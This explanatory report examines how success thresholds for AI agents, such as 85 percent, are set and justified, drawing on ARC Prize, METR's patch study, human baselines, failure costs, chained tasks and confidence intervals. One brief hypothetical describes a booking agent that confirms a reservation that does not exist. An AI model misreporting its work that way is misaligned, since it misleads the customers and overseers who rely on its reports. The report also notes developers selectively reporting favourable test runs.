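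The main survey had 177 questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family, taken from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The agents gave the same answer as their participant 68.85 percent of the time. The participants repeated their own earlier answers 81.25 percent of the time. The researchers divide one by the other:

normalised accuracy = agent's accuracy / participant's own consistency = 68.85 / 81.25 = 0.85

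The agents matched the participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This figure is neither a success rate, since the agents did not complete any tasks, nor a raw accuracy, since their answers differed from the participants' nearly a third of the time.

The division makes sense because nobody can expect an agent to predict answers that people give almost at random. But the score can exceed 1.0. Someone who answers yes to a question 90 percent of the time will repeat an earlier answer only 82 percent of the time, so an agent that always answers yes would score 0.90 / 0.82, or 1.10. For the same reason, a judge who always gives the majority's verdict can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with one another.

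The scale doesn't start at zero either. With an average of 3.7 possible answers per question, random guessing would be right 27 percent of the time, which gives a normalised accuracy of 0.33. Agents that knew only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 14 points. On a scale like kappa's, where guessing counts as 0 and the participants' own consistency as 1, the interview-based agents would score about 0.77:

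(68.85 − 27.03) / (81.25 − 27.03) = 0.77

The 85 percent figure also applies only to this survey. Park and colleagues compared correlations instead for two other measures, and the normalised figures were 0.80 for personality traits and 0.66 for games with real money.

The original agents ran on GPT-4o. A 2026 revision of the study used Claude Opus 5.5 and removed 27 questions that were too similar to those in the interview. The interview-based agents matched 69.4 percent of answers, hardly more than before. Agents that also knew the participant's answers to other survey questions did better. In a sample of 200 people, these agents matched 73 percent of the answers, while the people repeated 80 percent of their own, for a normalised accuracy of about 0.91. Yet the same kind of agent exaggerated the effects in five psychology experiments, typically by a factor of about five. A simulation that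 matches people's individual answers well may still be inaccurate for other purposes.

### What a rigorous human baseline requires

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, counts 146 papers that compare models with people on the task and 305 that don't.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, sets out what developers should disclose about a human baseline:

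- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them;
- how well they did, with a reason if the human figure is a different kind of statistic from the model's;
- how the human test differed from the model's, and what resources people could use.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgment.

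*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools when setting a human baseline. For tests of general mental abilities, the researchers propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would report the percentage of people an AI outperforms instead of comparing it with one human number. They are wary of using the single best person as the standard, because it is hard to estimate the uncertainty of a maximum.

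A representative sample of adults would be the wrong baseline for an agent that drafts contracts, because most adults never draft one. Burnell and colleagues say their approach doesn't replace testing a system on the work it will be used for.

By these standards, the ARC-AGI-3 study matches conditions well. People and AI systems received the same opening instructions and list of possible actions, and neither group was told that this was an ARC test. The foundation also reports how many people took part, what it paid them and how long the sessions lasted.

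It does less well on recruitment. The foundation says participants varied in age, education, income and type of work, but gives no numbers, and it describes the group that tried each environment as uncontrolled. People who can attend a session in San Francisco are unlikely to represent adults in general.

The headline result, that people can solve 100 percent of the environments, comes from a panel and isn't comparable with an AI's score, which measures one system's efficiency. Readers can calculate an average completion rate for the 25 public environments but not for the other 110. The foundation reports results by environment, not by person, so its table doesn't show what percentage of people an AI outperforms. To measure that, the foundation could recruit a new group, have each person attempt the same finished environments, and publish every person's score.

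## How a threshold such as 85 percent is justified

A company that wants its booking agent to reach 85 percent might mean any of three things. It could count each booking as a success if a judge scores it at least 85 out of 100. It could require 85 percent of bookings to succeed. Or it could require its automatic judge to give the same verdict as people on 85 percent of bookings.

An automatic judge can meet a bar of 85 percent for agreement with people and still make a bar of 85 percent for the agent's success rate impossible to meet. In the earlier example of 300 trials, the judge agreed with people 87 percent of the time, but it marked one in six successes as failures. With this judge, even an agent that succeeded in every trial would score only about 83 percent.

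### Cut-offs within one trial

METR used a cut-off of this kind in its study of AI-written patches. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch and also estimated how close it was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100 percent. METR then recounted the results, counting every patch rated at least 80 percent as a pass.

To find out how demanding this 80 percent cut-off was, METR applied it to human patches that the projects had already merged. About 85 percent of them met it, and METR calls the cut-off a fairly low bar. The 85 percent here is a result, not a threshold.

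Before any adjustment for the human results, the looser rule also raised the agents' average pass rate from about 23 to about 34 percent and narrowed the gap between the tests and the maintainers from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

Testing a cut-off only on accepted work can show that the cut-off is too strict, but not that it is too lenient. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected successful trials to train an agent that operates desktop software. A language model scored each trial from 0 to 1, and they kept those that scored at least 0.75. To check for both errors, three annotators who did not know the scores then labelled 960 trials, half from each side of the cut-off.

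| Judge's decision | Full success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (0.75 or more) | 475 | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected (below 0.75) | 25 | 406 | 49 |

The cut-off works well if only a complete success counts. It would be a poor choice for a user who accepts partial success, because 431 of the 480 rejected trials at least partially succeeded. The check also doesn't show that 0.75 is better than 0.70 or 0.80, which would require comparing the errors at each value.

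An average score does not show how often an agent succeeds. One agent's trials on 320 tasks had an average score of 0.71, but only 51 percent of the trials reached the cut-off for success. An average of 0.85 could come from an agent that scores 0.85 on every task, or from one that scores 1 on 85 percent of tasks and 0 on the rest.

When experts already do the work, evaluators can base the cut-off on what those experts would accept. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents write software for seven stages of a study of fruit flies. They asked whether a scientist would trust an agent's program enough to use it in place of their own, and set a tolerance for each stage with scientists in the field. A program that locates the flies' body parts could make errors up to 1.5 times as large as those of the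 scientists' program. A program that detects walking had to be at least 95 percent as accurate as theirs.

The researchers then tested how much these choices mattered. Doubling the tolerances left 92 percent of the verdicts unchanged, and halving them left 88 percent unchanged. But the success rates of some stages depended heavily on the tolerance. In the stage that calculates features of the flies' behaviour, ten of 12 trials passed at the chosen tolerance and none at half of it. In the stage that divides each leg's movement into steps, doubling the tolerance raised the number of passes from two to eight.

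Horstmann and colleagues also give an example of a cut-off that seems far too loose. In ScienceAgentBench, another test of scientific programming, a cell-counting task allows an average error of 30 cells per image. Some images contain as few as nine cells, so a program that found none in such an image would be off by only nine.

### Bars on agreement

WebJudge agrees with people 85.7 percent of the time, so it would just meet a threshold of 85 percent. No judge could meet that threshold on GDPval, because the experts disagree too much with one another. If an agent succeeds in only one trial in twenty, a judge could meet the threshold by marking every trial as a failure. A developer should therefore set the threshold separately for each set of trials, and also limit false acceptances and false rejections.

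### How the ARC Prize arrived at 85 percent

The best-known 85 percent threshold for a success rate comes from the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve the ARC grid puzzles. When it opened in June 2024, the organisers said people averaged 85 percent on the public evaluation tasks. About a day later, ARC Prize (2024) corrected this claim because researchers had tested people only on the easier public training tasks.

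The organisers now called the target "somewhat arbitrary" and said they had considered 95 to 100 percent. They said they kept 85 percent because of the existing research, and because it was high enough to consider the benchmark solved but low enough to allow for imperfections in the puzzles.

The existing research is a weak reason for choosing 85 percent because it concerns easier puzzles. Saying that 85 percent is high enough doesn't explain why 80 percent would be too low or 90 percent unnecessary. The remaining reason is that the threshold allows for imperfections, and the strength of that reason depends on how many of the puzzles are flawed.

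In 2025 the contest moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but kept the 85 percent threshold. ARC Prize offered $700,000 for reaching it on the private puzzles at a cost of about $2.50 per puzzle. Nobody won the prize, and the best entry scored 24 percent, as ARC Prize (2025) reported that December. Outside the contest, the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent on a different set of puzzles. A system that repeatedly refined Gemini 3 Pro's answers reached 54 percent, at about $30 per puzzle. Newer systems may well have passed these scores, but models that run over the internet cannot enter the contest.

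The 85 percent threshold matters less in 2026. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, published before the contest opened, the highest scorers share $500,000 whatever their scores, and a score of 85 percent earns a $200,000 bonus. Entries close on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December.

On the newer ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That figure can't be compared with the 85 percent bar, because it isn't the share of games the model completed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula used when the games came out in March:

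score for a level = (human's actions / AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An agent could score 85 percent by finishing every level with about 8 percent more actions than the human it is compared with. Another could get the same score by matching that human on most levels and failing the rest. The two agents would have very different success rates.

An arbitrary threshold can still work for a contest, since entrants need a clear, fixed target. Someone deciding whether to use an agent needs a better reason for choosing 85 percent.

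### Matching human performance

One possible reason is that the people who would otherwise do the work do no better under the same conditions.

On the original ARC puzzles, the average crowd worker scored 64 percent and the two individual testers scored 97 and 98 percent, so a threshold of 85 percent matches none of them. A threshold set at the human success rate would be 68 percent for patches, the share of human-written patches that maintainers accepted, and 60 percent for the No Man's Sky tasks on which Google DeepMind tested its agent. An evaluator who wants human parity should therefore measure the human success rate on the same tasks and use it as the threshold.

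Matching the human success rate is enough only if the agent's failures are no worse than people's. Suppose a travel agency's staff and its AI agent each fail on 15 percent of bookings. The staff report a failure at once, but the agent confirms a reservation that doesn't exist, so the customer may not find out until they reach the airport.

Horstmann and colleagues applied human parity strictly in one stage by requiring the agent's program to track flies at least as accurately as an established program that scientists use. None of the 12 trials passed. For stages without a known right answer, they suggest measuring how much two scientists' results differ and allowing the agent a similar difference. This would base the tolerance on a measurement, but they haven't yet tried it.

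### Allowing for flawed tasks

A threshold below 100 percent also makes sense if some tasks are impossible or have wrong reference answers. If 15 percent of the tasks are flawed in one of these ways, an agent that completes every sound task and fails every flawed one will succeed 85 percent of the time, so 85 percent is the right threshold.

The ARC puzzles don't seem to have that many flaws. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the original private puzzles and between them solved every one. The organisers also said in 2024 that people can solve every ARC task. A few puzzles may be ambiguous, but this evidence supports an allowance of perhaps 3 points, not 15.

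A threshold of 85 percent would be too high for SWE-bench Pro, because OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken. Even an agent that completed all the other tasks would have to pass half of the broken ones to reach 85 percent.

Lowering the threshold to allow for flawed tasks also allows failures on sound ones. If 5 percent of the tasks are flawed, an agent can meet a threshold of 85 percent while failing more than one in ten of the rest. It is better to repair or remove the flawed tasks. When agents kept failing on certain recordings of flies, Horstmann and colleagues investigated and found that the coordinates in the reference answer were flipped, a mistake that a lower threshold would have hidden.

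### What a failure costs

The cost of failure can also justify a bar, because it determines when an agent saves time. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and the agent's own time and fees are negligible. The person can check the agent's work in 10 minutes, always notices a failure, and then does the task from scratch. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating takes

10 + (1 − p) × 60 minutes

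on average. This is less than 60 minutes whenever p is above 10/60, or about 17 percent. An agent that fails four times out of five would still save a little time.

Now suppose nobody checks the work, and each failure costs 400 minutes, including the time to repair the damage and redo the task. Delegating then takes (1 − p) × 400 minutes on average, which is less than 60 only if p is above 85 percent. The bar changes with the cost of a failure and the quality of the check:

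| How the person uses the agent | Success rate above which it saves time |
|---|---|
| 10-minute check that catches every failure | 17 percent |
| 10-minute check that misses one failure in five, each costing 400 minutes | 61 percent |
| No check, 120 minutes lost per failure | 50 percent |
| No check, 400 minutes lost per failure | 85 percent |
| No check, 1,200 minutes lost per failure | 95 percent |

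An agent that succeeds 85 percent of the time is still worth checking if a reliable check exists. With the 10-minute check, delegating takes 19 minutes on average. Without it, each failure adds 400 minutes, and the average rises to 60. Skipping the check saves time only if the agent succeeds more than about 97 percent of the time. A threshold of 85 percent is therefore right here only if nobody can or will check the work.

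For long projects that are quick to check, the break-even success rate can be very low. In the Remote Labor Index, professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average. If one evaluator caught every failure, delegating to an agent would save time if it succeeded on more than about 2 percent of projects, or about 5 percent with three evaluators. The client's time to write the brief and the agent's fees would raise these figures.

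The calculation works best for someone who delegates many similar tasks and can absorb an occasional loss. Averages are a poor guide when a single failure could be disastrous, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a company's accounts. If the agent fails mostly on the tasks that take people longest to redo, the break-even rate is also higher than the formula gives.

### Several tasks in a row

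If a job consists of several tasks that must all succeed, each task needs a higher success rate than the job as a whole. Suppose an agent must find a flight, book it, reserve a hotel, arrange a transfer and file the expenses. If it has an 85 percent chance of succeeding at each task, and the results are independent, it completes the whole job about 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵). To complete the whole job 85 percent of the time, it would need a success rate of about 97 percent on each task.

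The results of the five tasks may not be independent. An agent might complete all five for ordinary trips and none for complicated ones, in which case the whole job would also succeed 85 percent of the time. But if no two tasks ever failed on the same trip, each would fail on a different 15 percent of trips, and only 25 percent of trips would go entirely right. When each task succeeds 85 percent of the time, the success rate for the whole job can therefore be anywhere from 25 to 85 percent.

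Checks between tasks can greatly raise the success rate for the whole job. If a person or program catches each failure and the agent gets a second attempt with the same chance of success, it completes each task 97.75 percent of the time and the whole job 89 percent of the time. This assumes that a failed attempt does no lasting damage and that the agent doesn't repeat its mistake.

An agent may also do worse on a task within a longer job than on the same task alone. Horstmann and colleagues tested this with agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They could grade three stages of the pipeline without relying on the results of earlier stages, so an earlier mistake couldn't cause a failure. The agents passed 16 of 18 trials when they did these stages separately, but 5 of 18 when they had to build the whole pipeline.

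The agents seem to have worked less carefully on each stage of the longer job. They wrote simpler programs and sometimes trained them for less time. Nearly half of the trained models they submitted for two of the stages broke the required format, which didn't happen when the agents did one stage at a time.

The last stage, which tests for differences between groups of flies, did depend on earlier results. The agents passed it in four of six trials when it was run on its own, but in none of the six full pipelines. When given correct results from every earlier stage, the agents passed it three times out of six. These samples are small, but they suggest that multiplying the success rates of separate tasks can overstate how often an agent will finish the whole job.

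### Time horizons at 50 and 80 percent

To calculate an agent's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its results and reads off the task length at a chosen success rate. If H is the 50 percent horizon, t is the time a person needs for a task, and b is the steepness of the curve, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(H / t)

METR mainly reports the horizon at 50 percent, and also publishes one at 80 percent. The 50 percent horizon is the most precise because the curve is steepest there, so a small error in the success rate changes the task length least. The 80 percent horizon is less precise but closer to the success rate that many users need.

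Take an invented agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours and an 80 percent horizon of two hours. The same curve gives these task lengths for higher success rates:

| Success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 hours |
| 80 percent | 2 hours |
| 85 percent | 80 minutes |
| 95 percent | 20 minutes |
| 99 percent | 3 minutes |

The last rows are much less certain. On this curve, a difference of one percentage point in the success rate changes the task length by about 5 percent near the 50 percent level, but more than doubles it near 99 percent. Broken tasks also matter more near 99 percent. If 2 percent of the tasks are impossible, no agent can reach a measured success rate of 99 percent at any task length.

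Neither level shows that an agent is dependable enough to leave unsupervised. At its 80 percent horizon, an agent fails one task in five, and it would complete five independent tasks of that length only 33 percent of the time. At its 50 percent horizon, it would complete all five about 3 percent of the time. Calling the invented agent capable of "ten-hour tasks" would therefore mislead someone who plans to leave it unsupervised.

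But the two levels don't have to be standards for use. A researcher who wants to know how quickly models are improving can choose the level that gives the most precise estimate. Similarly, an engineer might compare light bulbs by the time at which half have failed, though a customer who needs one bulb to last the winter would want a different figure.

The success criterion can matter more than the chosen threshold. In METR's patch study, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was roughly 39 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but only about 2 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. A horizon at 80 or even 95 percent would be little evidence of dependable work if it counted patches that maintainers would reject as successes.

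### How many trials it takes to show 85 percent

An agent that succeeds in 85 of 100 trials hasn't shown that its true success rate is at least 85 percent. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from about 77 to 91 percent. It contains every true rate p for which

|measured rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of independent trials. Unlike the simpler formula given earlier, it calculates the sampling error from each possible true rate instead of the measured one. This makes it more reliable near 0 and 100 percent. If an agent succeeded in all of 30 trials, for example, the simpler formula would give a margin of error of zero.

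To show with this interval that the rate is above 85 percent, the lower end must be above 85 percent. The measured rate therefore has to be higher than the bar, especially with few trials:

| Independent trials | Successes needed | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 100 percent |
| 50 | 48 | 96 percent |
| 100 | 92 | 92 percent |
| 300 | 268 | 89.3 percent |
| 1,000 | 873 | 87.3 percent |

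Even a perfect record isn't enough with fewer than 22 trials. These figures assume that every verdict is correct and that each trial uses a different task, drawn at random from the work the agent will do.

Such a strict test will reject many agents that are good enough. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent would pass only about a third of the time with 100 trials, and roughly 70 percent of the time with 300. Requiring only a measured rate of 85 percent makes it more likely that an agent with a true rate below 85 percent will pass. With 100 trials, an agent with a true rate of 80 percent would pass about 13 percent of the time.

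The choice between the two rules depends on which mistake is worse. A team choosing an agent to draft internal notes can reasonably accept a measured success rate of 85 percent. If the 85 percent threshold comes from the calculation in which each unchecked failure loses 400 minutes, the team should require the lower end of the interval to be above 85 percent, because below that rate the agent wastes time on average.

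### Fixing the bar before the results

A developer who sets the threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the agent meets. If the agent scores 82 percent, for example, the developer may decide that 80 percent is enough. A developer can also keep the threshold fixed, run several versions of the test and report only the best result. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 80 percent, and its developer runs four independent tests of 100 trials each, with slightly different prompts that don't affect the success rate. The chance that at least one test shows 85 percent or more is over 40 percent, and reporting only that test would make the agent appear to meet an 85 percent threshold. Adding trials until the measured rate happens to cross 85 percent has a similar effect.

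Two tests of the same model can give very different results if the test conditions are not fixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's official test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3 percent from its own run, in which it changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between actions and summarised older material instead of losing it. The two runs may also have used different games, so the settings may not explain the whole difference. If the threshold had been 30 percent, the model would have failed in ARC Prize's software and passed in OpenAI's run.

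François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, responded that general settings available to all users are acceptable, but software built for the benchmark is not. He also wanted developers to report the settings and the cost. This rule is sensible, and most useful when everyone agrees to it before the test.

A developer should write down the threshold, the tasks, the agent's software and settings, how many attempts the agent gets, the success criterion, and who or what judges success. The plan should also state the number of trials, how to treat cheating and broken tasks, and whether the measured success rate or the lower end of its confidence interval has to meet the threshold.

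Anyone who sets a threshold must also state whether it applies to a raw or a normalised rate. METR's patch study normalised the agent's acceptance rate by dividing it by 68 percent, the rate at which maintainers accepted human patches that the projects had already merged. A normalised rate of 85 percent would therefore mean that maintainers accepted about 58 percent of the agent's patches (0.85 × 0.68). A raw rate of 85 percent would be 125 percent after normalisation. The normalised figure would badly mislead a client who reads "85 percent" as the share of usable patches.

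Sometimes the results show that the criterion was wrong. Horstmann and colleagues found that agents kept failing on two features of the flies' movement because the evaluation was too strict, so they wrote separate tests for those features. Keeping the original criterion would have made the success rate less accurate. It is safest to find such faults in a pilot run, correct the criterion for every agent, and then test the agents on new tasks without changing the criterion again.
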